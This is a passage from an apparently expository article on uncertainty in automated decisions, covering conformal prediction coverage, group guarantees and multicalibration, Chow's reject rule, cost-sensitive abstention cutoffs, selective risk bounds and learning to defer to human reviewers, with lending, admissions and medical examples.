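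The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new borrower and the 20 old ones are random draws from the same population, her score is equally likely to land in any of 21 positions. The chance that it is among the lowest 19 is 19/21, or 90.5%. Taking the 18th score, the ordinary 90th percentile, would give only 18/21, or 86%, which is why the formula uses n + 1. The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model, so a poor model also reaches 90%, but with larger sets.

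The argument depends on the new people resembling the calibration set. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) applied the method to tissue images from clinics that had supplied no training data, and the coverage of the prediction sets fell below the target. It recovered after they recalibrated on 1,000 images from the new clinics. A lender has this problem from the start because its calibration set contains only applicants it approved, so the guarantee does not extend to the kind of people it has been refusing.

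### Sets with more than one outcome

A set with several outcomes is a natural trigger for human review, especially when those outcomes call for different decisions. Eli's set has two outcomes, but the lender may lend in either case. Femi's set has one outcome that calls for approval and one that calls for refusal, so his case is the better use of a reviewer's time.

The 90% guarantee applies to all sets together, so sets with one outcome can be wrong more than 10% of the time. Mehrtens and colleagues give two ways of reaching 90% set coverage when the outcome is yes or no. In one, 80% of people get a correct single outcome, 10% get a wrong one and 10% get both outcomes, so 11% of single-outcome sets are wrong. In the other, 90% get both outcomes and 10% get a wrong single one, so all single-outcome sets are wrong. Real models are usually much closer to the first, but a designer who wants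 to let the model decide single-outcome cases should measure their error rate directly.

Sets also tend to give little information for yes-or-no decisions. When the same researchers grouped seven skin conditions as benign or malignant, most sets at high targets contained conditions of both kinds, which doesn't help a doctor choose a treatment.

### What an average of 90% can hide

Mehrtens and colleagues show how an average can hide low coverage for a small group, using a hypothetical skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are Black. Overall set coverage would be about 90% even if it were 92% for white patients and only 62% for Black patients. In their real data on skin conditions, coverage was above the promised level for harmless moles and below it for all six other conditions, including melanoma.

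The smaller the group, the worse its coverage can be. With an overall target of 90%, coverage can be as low as 80% for a group that makes up half the population, if every miss falls in that group. It can be as low as zero for a group that makes up a tenth or less. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients and wrong for everyone under 25.

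### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for each person

What each patient wants is coverage for people with exactly her features:

P(true outcome is in the set | features = x) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every x

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) prove that no useful method can guarantee, for every possible population, that each person's prediction set contains their true outcome with probability at least 1 − α. If the outcome is a number, the prediction range must be infinitely wide for anyone whose exact features have zero probability of recurring. If the outcome is a category, Vovk showed that each category must appear in such a person's set with probability at least 1 − α. For a yes-or-no outcome and a 90% target, the set therefore contains at least 1.8 of the two possible answers on average.

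*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) notes that when features vary continuously, no past case matches a new borrower exactly, so the data contain no direct information about how outcomes vary for people like her. Imagine two populations that are identical except that, in the second, everyone within a tiny range of her features defaults. No past borrower falls in that range, so the lender's records look the same in both. A method that leaves "default" out of her prediction set in the first population will also leave it out in the second, where she does default. To be safe in both, the method has to include "default". The same argument applies to "repay", so her set has to contain both outcomes.

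One procedure that meets the requirement has, for each person, a 90% chance of returning every possible outcome and otherwise returns an empty set. Barber and colleagues mention it to show that the formal guarantee can hold for a method that provides no information.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, but it is nearly as impractical. Suppose the prediction sets miss 2% of people. When everyone's features are unique, a list of features can pick out exactly those people, and adding another 8% of the population makes a group of the required size with only 80% coverage. To rule out all such groups, the sets can miss at most 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, of the population. This requires 99.5% coverage across the whole population, and they proved that no method can do essentially better.

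These results apply to methods that assume nothing about the population. Lei and Wasserman showed that coverage can approach the target for each set of features as data accumulate, if outcomes vary smoothly with those features. This assumption is hard to rely on for exceptions, because their outcomes often differ from those of people with similar recorded features. Later research has mostly weakened the coverage requirement instead, which *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes as a partial bypass of the impossibility result.

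The impossibility result does not apply when many people share the same features. In the admissions example, 90 of 100 applicants with the same major and grades would struggle. A prediction set containing only "struggle" has exactly 90% coverage for these applicants, so it meets the strict requirement but misses the ten who would do well. Even coverage for each exact combination of features would not protect people whose decisive fact is missing from the file.

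### Guarantees for named groups

Guarantees are easier to give for groups than for individuals because groups supply repeated observations, as Lei and Wasserman point out. The simplest approach is to calibrate each group separately, with its own scores and threshold, so that each group gets the full guarantee. A group needs at least 9 calibration cases for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list and the set has to contain everything.

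Vovk also allows groups defined by the outcome, so a university could require 90% coverage among applicants who would succeed, as well as among those who would struggle. In the admissions example, identical files produce identical sets, so the only way to cover the ten promising applicants is to put "succeed" in all 100 sets. All 100 would then go to a reviewer, who might notice the work experience. This is a lot of work for reviewers, and the method also requires records of how such applicants performed, which a university that has always rejected them doesn't have.

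Most people belong to several groups. An applicant may be a woman, over 60 and self-employed. Separate calibration would require a cell for each combination of groups. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* that K overlapping groups can produce up to 2^K cells, which is 1,024 for ten groups.

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) avoids the cells by making each person's threshold the sum of one adjustment for every group she belongs to. For a 90% target, the adjustments minimise a total penalty of 0.9 for each unit by which a score exceeds its threshold and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. With a single threshold for everyone, the penalty is lowest when 10% of the scores lie above it, because raising the threshold slightly then removes 0.9 ×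 10% and adds 0.1 × 90%, which are equal. When each group has its own adjustment, the same balance must hold within each group. The calculation also includes the new person, using the score that each candidate outcome would give her.

For K groups and n calibration cases, set coverage in a group G then satisfies

1 − α ≤ set coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + K / ((n + 1) × share of G)

The upper limit on coverage, which assumes that scores vary continuously, indicates how oversized the sets might be. With ten groups, 10,000 calibration cases and a group that makes up 5% of the population, coverage for that group lies between 90% and 92%. With 1,000 cases, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so the sets could be much larger than necessary. If there are more distinct groups than calibration cases, the method returns every possible outcome for everyone.

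Other researchers have extended the kinds of groups a designer can name. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers overlapping groups defined by features and outcome together. Bao and colleagues' method handles attributes, such as race, that are known during calibration but hidden when the decision is made.

All these guarantees are averages over the calibration sets that an institution might have drawn, but it has only one. Vovk shows that, with 95% confidence, the true miss rate for a particular calibration set is at most α + √(ln 20 / 2n), where α is the target miss rate and n is the number of calibration cases. For a 10% target, this is about 14% with 1,000 cases and 22% with 100. If a group has its own threshold, n counts only that group's cases. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a similar bound for overlapping groups, in which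 the possible shortfall in coverage is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population.

### Multicalibration

A related approach improves the probabilities themselves. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) addresses a weakness of ordinary calibration. Suppose 60% of borrowers in a poor district repay, and a lender gives each of them a 0.6 probability of repaying. The prediction is calibrated for the district, but it harms residents with steady jobs, 90% of whom repay.

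Their remedy is multicalibration, which means calibration within every group in a rich family of groups. For every group S in the family and every predicted value v, apart from slices too small to judge,

|v − average true probability among members of S with prediction v| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. The groups may overlap, but each must be large enough and a simple computation must be able to identify its members from the data. One such family contains every group defined by four recorded attributes. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, that is about 440,000 groups. If "lives in the district and has a steady job" is one of them, a prediction of 0.6 for its members breaks the rule.

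The training procedure finds a group and a predicted value for which the average outcome doesn't match the prediction, shifts those predictions, and repeats until no violation remains. It can start from any existing model and does not make the model less accurate, as measured by squared error. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups, but the number of training cases needed grows only with the logarithm of that number. Protecting smaller groups requires much more data. In the simplest bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give, which they later improve, halving the size of the smallest protected group multiplies the required data by 64. They also explain that the procedure cannot protect every possible group, because that would require essentially perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample.

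Multicalibration therefore helps people whom training has lumped together with others, but only if the records can distinguish them.

### What recent audits found

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited forecasts of Alzheimer's progression, using two groups of research volunteers and two forecasting models. Overall coverage was on target, but in 57 of the 68 combinations of high-risk group, model and target checked, a standard method covered the high-risk group less often than it should have. A single threshold for everyone fell short for 44% of these groups, and separate thresholds fell short for 71%.

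They trace the failures to two causes. Some groups are harder to predict, so a threshold based on everyone is too low for them however much data there is. Other groups are too rare for a reliable threshold of their own. When a group had too few cases, the researchers used its highest observed score instead of an infinitely wide range, and with n cases this covers only n/(n + 1) of new patients on average. Patients with more severe dementia suffered from both problems:

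| Method | Coverage, 90% target | Coverage, 95% target | Relative width, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 82.5% | 87.5% | 1.0 |
| Separate threshold for the group | 77.5% | 72.5% | 1.0 |
| Separate threshold, pooled calibration data | 90.0% | 95.0% | 2.1 |

Pooling means training the model several times, each time leaving out different patients, so nearly everyone can serve as a calibration case. It restored the coverage but made the ranges about twice as wide. The figures are rough because they come from only 40 visits. Patients with both severe dementia and a genetic risk factor provided only about 12 calibration cases even after pooling, and their coverage stayed near 91%, below the 95% target.

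An auditor who checked only demographic groups could have missed most of the shortfall in coverage. Coverage was on target on average across groups defined by sex, age, education and race, but fell 6.1 percentage points short for groups defined by clinical risk. Despite the on-target demographic average, coverage was about five points short for people over 80 and up to nine points short for people with little education.

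Improving coverage for one group can also lead to larger prediction sets for people outside it. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on hospital records and found that those that improved coverage for sensitive groups often produced much larger sets. They propose calibrating each patient's prediction set with data from others whose prediction errors behave similarly, so that nobody has to name the groups in advance. An institution with many extra records of a rare group could also use them to train a better model instead of using them for calibration.

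Checking coverage one group at a time requires many cases in each group. With 50 people in a group and true coverage of 90%, chance alone can move the observed coverage by eight points. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) suggests training a second model to predict, from a person's features, whether their prediction set will contain the true outcome. If coverage is 90% for everyone, no such model can beat a constant prediction of 90% on new cases, except by luck. If a model beats it by more than luck would explain, coverage is uneven, and the model's predictions indicate where. The size of its advantage gives a lower bound on the unevenness, so finding no advantage doesn't prove that coverage is even.

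### The reference-class problem

Every attainable guarantee applies to a group, and someone has to choose the group. Suppose a self-employed piano tuner who moved house last year applies for a loan, and the lender looks up how similar borrowers did.

| Comparison group | Past borrowers | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 91% |
| Self-employed people | 1,200 | 84% |
| Self-employed piano tuners | 60 | 95% |
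| Self-employed piano tuners who moved last year | 3 | 67% |

All four frequencies are correct and she belongs to all four groups, so the records alone are not enough to determine which figure is her probability of repaying. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and the logician John Venn discussed it in the nineteenth century. A common answer is to use the narrowest group with enough data. But someone has to judge how much data is enough, and another fact about her, such as a long contract with a concert hall, would place her in a different narrow group.

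In a learned policy, the choice of whom to compare a person with is implicit in the data's columns and in which people the model treats as similar. Multicalibration requires predictions to be right on average within each group in a family of groups, but someone still has to choose the family, and the piano tuner still gets one number. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define a person's true probability as conditional on all the information available to the algorithm, so under that definition it changes when the lender adds a column. If the lender quotes the tuner an 84% chance of repaying, she can reasonably ask which borrowers it compared her with, and argue that other piano tuners are a better comparison.

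## Setting the point at which the model abstains

Whatever comparison group the lender uses for the piano tuner, it must decide whether the resulting confidence estimate is good enough to act on. If it isn't, the model abstains, meaning it makes no decision on her case, regardless of what happens to the case next. The right cutoff depends on how much harm errors and abstentions do, and on how many cases the institution can handle some other way.

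### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong decision costs L and abstaining costs c. If the model has a probability r of being wrong about a person, letting it decide costs r × L on average. Abstaining is cheaper when r × L is greater than c, so the model should abstain when

r > c / L

Engineers call this Chow's rule. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described it as the optimum rule for pattern-recognition systems. It is optimal because the total loss is a sum over people, so choosing the option with the lower loss for each person gives the lowest total.

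In the running example, an error costs 1,000 dollars and a review costs 100, so the model should abstain when its chance of error is above 10%. The expected cost of an automatic decision is 30 dollars in band A, 150 in band B and 400 in band C, so under Chow's rule the model abstains on bands B and C. This calculation leaves out the cost of the reviewer's mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds the reviewer's error rate, and then only band C is worth reviewing.

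For a yes-or-no outcome, the rule sets two cutoffs on the probability of "yes". With c/L at 0.1, the model answers "no" below 0.1 and "yes" above 0.9, and abstains in between. If c/L is above 0.5, the model never abstains, because the more likely answer always has at least an even chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of each cutoff the probability falls. With c/L at 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A designer therefore needs accurate probabilities near the cutoffs but can tolerate rough ones elsewhere.

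Errors in the estimated probabilities matter near the cutoffs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when these estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate cutoff for each class. This could help a lender whose model is overconfident when it predicts default but not when it predicts repayment.

### Coverage and selective risk

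A cutoff determines the model's coverage, which is the share of cases it decides itself, and its selective risk, which is the error rate among those cases.

| Bands the model decides | Coverage | Errors among decided cases | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100% | 910 of 10,000 | 9.1% |
| A and B | 90% | 510 of 9,000 | 5.7% |
| A only | 70% | 210 of 7,000 | 3.0% |

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Neither is very informative alone, because a vendor could truthfully advertise 97% accuracy for this policy while leaving 3,000 of the 10,000 applicants for someone else to decide.

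Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the abstention rate changes with the cutoff. When the lender raises the tolerated chance of error past 40%, the model also decides band C, another 10% of applicants with a 40% chance of error each, which adds 4 percentage points to the overall error rate. Bands A and B contribute 2.1 and 3 points, for a total of 9.1%. The calculation doesn't require outcomes, so a lender could apply it to people it has always refused. But the result is only as accurate as the probabilities, and the lender cannot check their calibration for those people.

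Some institutions cannot weigh an abstention against an error, especially when errors harm someone's health and reviews cost money. They can instead fix a maximum selective risk and decide as many cases as possible, or fix a coverage and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as weighing abstentions against errors. The model decides the cases with risk below a cutoff and abstains on those above it. If many people are tied at the cutoff, it may have to choose at random which of their cases to decide.

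Suppose the lender wants a selective risk of at most 5%. The risk in band A is well below that, but the risk in bands A and B together is above it. The best solution is for the model to decide all 7,000 cases in band A and 1,400 of the 2,000 in band B, which gives 420 errors in 8,400 decisions. The model's scores don't distinguish the 1,400 from the other 600, so a lottery determines who gets a review.

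A policy can meet a target for average risk while exposing some people to a much higher risk. In the example, each of those 1,400 people faces a 15% chance of error, although the policy's selective risk is 5%. In the solution that Franc and colleagues derive, the cutoff for an individual's risk is never below the target for the average, because very safe cases offset riskier ones. An institution that wants nobody to face a risk above 5% has to apply that limit to each person's estimated risk, which reduces coverage to 70% in the example.

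### When the two errors do unequal harm

The calculation so far treats all errors alike, but wrongly refusing someone a benefit often does more damage than wrongly granting it. Let p be the probability that an applicant qualifies. Suppose a wrongful denial costs 5,000 dollars, a wrongful grant costs 500 and a review costs 100. A denial is wrong with probability p and a grant is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected costs are:

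- deny: 5,000 × p
- grant: 500 × (1 − p)
- review: 100

Denying is cheaper than reviewing when p is below 100/5,000, or 0.02. Granting is cheaper when 1 − p is below 100/500, or 0.2, which means p is above 0.8. Everyone with p between 0.02 and 0.8 should get a review.

| Probability of qualifying | Cost of denying | Cost of granting | Cost of reviewing | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 495 | 100 | Deny |
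| 0.05 | 250 | 475 | 100 | Review |
| 0.50 | 2,500 | 250 | 100 | Review |
| 0.90 | 4,500 | 50 | 100 | Grant |

The model gives the applicant in the second row a 95% probability of not qualifying. A policy with a single 90% confidence cutoff would deny her automatically, but this one sends her to a reviewer.

Cen and Raghavan require more certainty when the potential harm is greater, and these cutoffs quantify that requirement. A wrongful denial does ten times as much harm as a wrongful grant, so the tolerated chance of error is 2% for a denial and 20% for a grant. If a wrongful denial cost 50,000 dollars, the limit would be 0.2%. Cen and Raghavan also argue that when the potential harm is high, the decision maker should start by presuming that the person is an exception. The cutoffs have a similar effect, because when a file contains little useful information, the model's probability stays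 near the overall share of applicants who qualify, which will usually fall in the review range.

For the gravest harms, no realistic probability of error may be low enough to let the model decide. Cen and Raghavan cite *Woodson v. North Carolina*, a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the individual offender. Mandatory minimum sentences still exist for many other crimes. In the terms used here, coverage for death sentencing is zero, meaning the model abstains in every case.

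Other researchers have used the same arithmetic with different costs. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, sets the costs of a miss, a false alarm and a review at 100 to 3 to 1. The model can then answer "no" automatically if the chance of error is at most 1%, and "yes" if it is at most 33%. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), the highest cost at which review was still worthwhile rose from 0.82 to 4.35 units as the penalty for a missed case rose from 5 to 50.

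If review is impossible, a single cutoff has to separate denials from grants. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives this cutoff for kidneys from deceased donors, which can be kept in the regular allocation sequence or routed outside it. If wrongly keeping a kidney in the sequence has a loss of 1 and wrongly taking it out has a loss of β, the model should keep it in when the probability that it belongs there is at least 1/(1 + β). The paper reports results for seven values of β from 0.1 to 9, which lower the cutoff from 0.91 to 0.10. In the benefits example, β is 10 and the cutoff is about 0.09. At that cutoff, either automatic decision has an expected cost of about 455 dollars, so a review that costs more is never worthwhile.

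The cutoffs depend heavily on whose losses the institution counts. If the agency ignored the applicant's losses and counted only its own cost of correcting a wrongful denial, say 500 dollars, it would automatically deny everyone with p below 0.2, including some people with almost a one-in-five chance of qualifying.

Limited reviewing time also moves the cutoffs. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) searches for the best pair of cutoffs among those that keep the expected number of reviews within a budget. An agency that has already set its costs can get the same effect by raising the cost it assigns to each review until the queue is short enough. At 250 dollars, it would deny below 0.05 and grant above 0.5. It would then accept two and a half times the chance of a wrongful denial as before, even though the harm of one is the same.

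### Keeping selective risk below a target

The true error rate above a given cutoff is unknown, but a designer can estimate it from held-out cases with known outcomes. If she tries many cutoffs and keeps the one with the best result, that result may be due to luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure that accounts for this and works with any trained model and any confidence estimate.

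1. The designer sorts the held-out cases by confidence and tries a cutoff in the middle.
2. She counts the m cases above the cutoff and the k errors among them.
3. She calculates an upper limit b for the true error rate. This is the rate at which k or fewer errors in m cases would have a probability of only δ:

   sum over j from 0 to k of (m choose j) × bʲ × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ

4. If b is below the target, she lowers the cutoff so that the model decides more cases. Otherwise she raises it. She then repeats the calculation, halving the range of possible cutoffs each time.

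With 5,000 held-out cases, the search takes 13 rounds. Each round can give a wrong result by chance, so the designer divides the total probability of error she will accept by 13 and uses the result as δ. The selective risk is then below the final limit with the chosen level of confidence.

The error rate a designer can promise depends on the number of cases tested. Suppose a designer tests one cutoff and finds errors in 4% of the decided cases. The 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate is about 7.1% with 200 decided cases, 5.2% with 1,000 and 4.8% with 2,000, so only the largest sample supports a promise of at most 5%.

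Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on image classification, allowing only a 0.1% chance that the true error rate would exceed the guaranteed limit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with the model classifying 78% of the images and abstaining on the rest. The observed error rate on new images was 0.92%. On harder tasks, the model had to abstain much more often to meet the same guarantee.

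| Task and network | Coverage with a 2% target | Coverage with a 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories), VGG-16 | 85% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), VGG-16 | 21% | 45% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories), VGG-16 | 23% | 43% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories), ResNet-50 | 26% | 49% |

The observed error rate stayed below the target in all eight cases. The last two rows show that a better network can abstain less often and still meet the same target.

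These networks are old, but researchers still compare new methods with the procedure, as *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) does. The procedure originally counted all errors equally. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) summarises later methods that can limit whichever error rate the designer chooses, so an agency could set a separate limit for wrongful denials.

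Many practitioners skip the upper limit and adjust the cutoff until the observed error rate is below the target, then describe the system as "risk-controlled". *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) warns that this gives no guarantee. An auditor should therefore ask for the observed error rate, the number of held-out cases above the cutoff, and how the designer calculated the limit.

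### When the population shifts

Like the guarantee of conformal prediction, this one holds only if future cases come from the same population as the held-out ones. Suppose a lender has shown that the error rate in band A is below 5%, and then a large local employer closes. A fifth of new applicants in band A are now former employees whose files look as good as before but whose predictions are wrong 15% of the time. Predictions for the other applicants are still wrong 3% of the time, so the error rate in the band rises to 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 15%, or 5.4%. The model's confidence scores don't change, so the lender won't notice until loans start to fail.

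*False Sense of Safety* tested this cause directly on signal data. When the mix of groups changed, error rates exceeded the guaranteed limit, and a controlled comparison traced the excess to the broken assumption rather than the methods for choosing a cutoff. A more cautious cutoff for each group reduced the problem but had some drawbacks.

Reweighting the held-out cases to match the new population can restore the guarantee if people with the same file still have the same chance of each outcome. This would not help the lender in the example, because the files look the same as before but now relate differently to repayment.

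A shift can even cause a stricter cutoff to lower accuracy. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which raising the cutoff never lowers accuracy. For any two confidence levels, the model's average accuracy on the cases between them must be no higher than its average accuracy on the cases above the higher level. The three bands meet this condition because their accuracy rises with confidence, from 60% to 85% to 97%.

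Doku tested the condition on film recommendations, online shopping and hospital triage. It nearly always held when the uncertainty came from too little data about a person or item. It failed on film ratings when the test data came from a later period than the training data. A confidence score based on the number of past ratings violated the condition three times, as often as abstaining at random did, because long-standing users had many ratings but their tastes had changed. Basing the score on disagreement within an ensemble, or on how recent the ratings were, reduced the violations to one or two.

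The same study tested an apparently more direct approach, labelling the cases that a model got badly wrong as exceptions and training a second model to recognise them. The second model's AUROC was about 0.71 on the training data but 0.61 to 0.62 on three shifted test samples. The labels depend on one model's errors at one time, so a detector trained on them can go out of date along with the model.

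### Why real models fall short of ideal abstention

Even without a shift, a policy abstains on many people it would have judged correctly and misjudges some of those it decides on. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real models with an ideal one that makes the same predictions but ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one. If the model's accuracy on all cases is a and its coverage is q, the ideal model's accuracy on the cases it decides is 100% when q is at most a, and a/q when q is larger.

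The model in the running example is right about 90.9% of applicants. At 90% coverage, an ideal policy would abstain on all 910 applicants the model gets wrong, so it would be right about everyone it decided. The real policy is right about 94.3% of the applicants it decides, which is 5.7 percentage points below the ideal. No real policy can close this gap completely, because that would require knowing in advance which predictions were wrong.

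Rabanser and Papernot prove that the sum of several terms limits how large the gap can be:

gap ≤ noise + approximation + ranking + statistical error + shift and other practical faults

- **Noise** is, as before, what the recorded facts leave undetermined.
- **Approximation** error is how far the model falls short of the best possible prediction from those facts.
- **Ranking** error is the accuracy lost by deciding the wrong people. It compares the people the model chose with an equally large set chosen by their true chances of a correct prediction.
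- **Statistical** error comes from measuring accuracy on a limited number of cases, and shrinks in proportion to the square root of that number.
- The last term covers shifts in the population and imperfect training.

The 40% error rate in band C could come from either noise or poor ranking. If each of the band's 1,000 members has a 60% chance of a correct prediction, nobody can do better with the same facts. But if the facts could separate 600 people whom the model always gets right from 400 whom it always gets wrong, a better confidence estimate would let the model decide the 600 and abstain on the 400.

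To test the effect of model capacity, Rabanser and Papernot trained small, medium and large networks on CIFAR-100 and measured the area between the real and ideal accuracy curves over all levels of coverage. The full results, in Rabanser's doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), show that the area was 0.086 for the small network, 0.033 for the medium one and 0.031 for the large one, so nearly all of the improvement came from the first increase in capacity.

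The gaps were also larger on images whose labels people disagreed about. A small test with language models showed the same pattern. For the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the area was 0.107 on a broad set of exam questions, 0.018 on the easiest quarter of them and 0.316 on the quarter with the most disagreement. The overall area was 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version. Shifts in the data also increased the area, from 0.004 on clean CIFAR-10 images to 0.106 on those most distorted by blur, noise and other changes.

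A designer can use the decomposition to help choose a remedy, but not to calculate exactly how much each cause contributes to the gap, because the sum is only an upper limit and one change can affect several terms. A larger network, for example, can improve both the predictions and the ranking of people. The decomposition also counts all errors equally, so an agency that cares more about wrongful denials would need a different version.

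### Why recalibration does not change who comes first

Most methods for recalibrating poor confidence estimates, such as Platt scaling, leave the order of people unchanged. Suppose a correction turns reported confidences of 99%, 93% and 75% into 97%, 85% and 60%. If the institution has time to review a tenth of applicants, it reviews those with the lowest confidence scores, who are the same people before and after the correction. Selective risk at 90% coverage is therefore unchanged too.

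Recalibration still matters for an institution that uses a fixed cutoff. Under Chow's rule with a 10% limit, the model would decide cases in band B if it reported a 7% chance of error and abstain if it reported 15%. Recalibration therefore helps the institution choose how many cases the model abstains on, but it doesn't change which people are selected at any given number.

Rabanser and Papernot tested this with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. On CIFAR-100, they compared it with uncorrected confidence and an ensemble of five networks.

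| Network | Gap, uncorrected | Gap, temperature scaling | Gap, ensemble | Calibration error, uncorrected | Calibration error, temperature scaling | Calibration error, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| Medium | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| Large | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.030 |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the small network's calibration error but barely changed its gap. The ensemble reduced the gap for all three networks because averaging several models changes the order of cases.

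Temperature scaling can't change how cases rank by confidence when there are two possible outcomes. With three or more it can, though rarely, because a person's highest probability after scaling also depends on how the rest was divided among the other outcomes. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, two cases have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512, and dividing the raw scores by three changes these to 0.411 and 0.428. Rounding confidence into a few bins can do harm because it discards the order within each bin.

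A correction that uses more than the confidence score can improve how people are ranked by confidence. Suppose the model gives 90% confidence for both an employee and a self-employed applicant, but past predictions at that level were right for 95% of employees and only 75% of self-employed people. Correcting each group separately puts the self-employed applicant's confidence below the employee's, so she is more likely to get a review. Multicalibration makes this kind of correction for many overlapping groups at once.

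As with set coverage, a designer can train a second model to predict where the first one fails. If it predicts errors on new cases better than the first model's own confidence does, the ordering of cases can be improved. Rabanser and Papernot found that a second model had almost no advantage on CIFAR-10, but did much better than both uncorrected and temperature-scaled confidence on CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs. In the admissions example, a second model would not identify the promising applicants, because their files look like everyone else's.

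## Choosing which cases go to a human reviewer

When a model abstains, a human reviewer usually decides instead. Reviewers also make mistakes, sometimes about the same people, so the cases the model is least certain about are not always the ones to send. Deferral means taking the reviewer's expected accuracy into account when deciding whether to send a case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but often misses a form without pigment. If the doctor reviewing those cases would miss this form even more often, the patients are better off with the model's uncertain prediction.

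### When review is worth its price

Let r be the model's probability of error for one person and e the reviewer's. An error costs L and a review costs c. The expected costs are:

- model decides: r × L
- reviewer decides: e × L + c

Review is cheaper when

r − e > c / L

Chow's rule leaves out e, the reviewer's expected loss on a case. Madras and colleagues prove that the rule is equivalent to the approach that includes e if e is the same for every case, because e then only shifts the cutoff. In the running example, e differs between bands, so this result does not apply.

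| Band | Model's error rate | Reviewers' error rate | Gain from review | Price (c/L) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.10 | Model |
| B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.10 | Model |
| C | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Reviewer |

Under Chow's rule, bands B and C would go to reviewers, at a total cost of $1,000,000 in errors and reviews. Using the model's decision in every case would cost $910,000, and sending only band C to reviewers would cost $860,000.

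The gain can also vary within a band. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 people in band B are self-employed, and the model is wrong about 15% of both groups. Reviewers are wrong about 3% of the self-employed people and 15% of the rest. The gain is then 0.12 for the self-employed people and zero for the rest, so the institution should send those 500 to reviewers, even though the model is no less certain about them than about the rest.

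Comparing the model's error rate with the reviewers' matters for exceptions because a model can be confident about people whom reviewers judge much more accurately. In the admissions example, the model is wrong about 10% of the 100 applicants with the same major and grades. If reviewers can see work experience and are wrong about only 2%, review lowers the error rate by 8 percentage points. A rule that defers cases only when review lowers the error rate by more than 5 points would send all 100 applicants to reviewers. The same rule would leave a group to the model if the model were wrong about 30% of them and reviewers about 29%.

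### Training a model to defer

Nobody knows r and e for a new person, so a designer has to learn them, or at least learn which is larger. Madras and colleagues proposed training the model and the deferral decision together, and called this learning to defer. Their model has a second output, π(x), the probability of deferring a person with recorded facts x. Training minimises the expected loss of the whole arrangement:

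(1 − π(x)) × model's loss + π(x) × (reviewer's loss + fee for deferring)

They tested this on COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants, using a second model as the reviewer. The reviewer was also given data on whether each defendant had gone on to commit a violent offence, and its error rate was 24%, compared with 29% for the first model. In one test, they reversed each of the reviewer's decisions about younger defendants with a probability of 30%, which made the reviewer less accurate overall than the first model. The best combinations of the two still beat either alone, because they sent more of the older defendants to the reviewer. This shows that training can find a reviewer's strengths, but no real judge could have this reviewer's extra information, which was part of the outcome being predicted.

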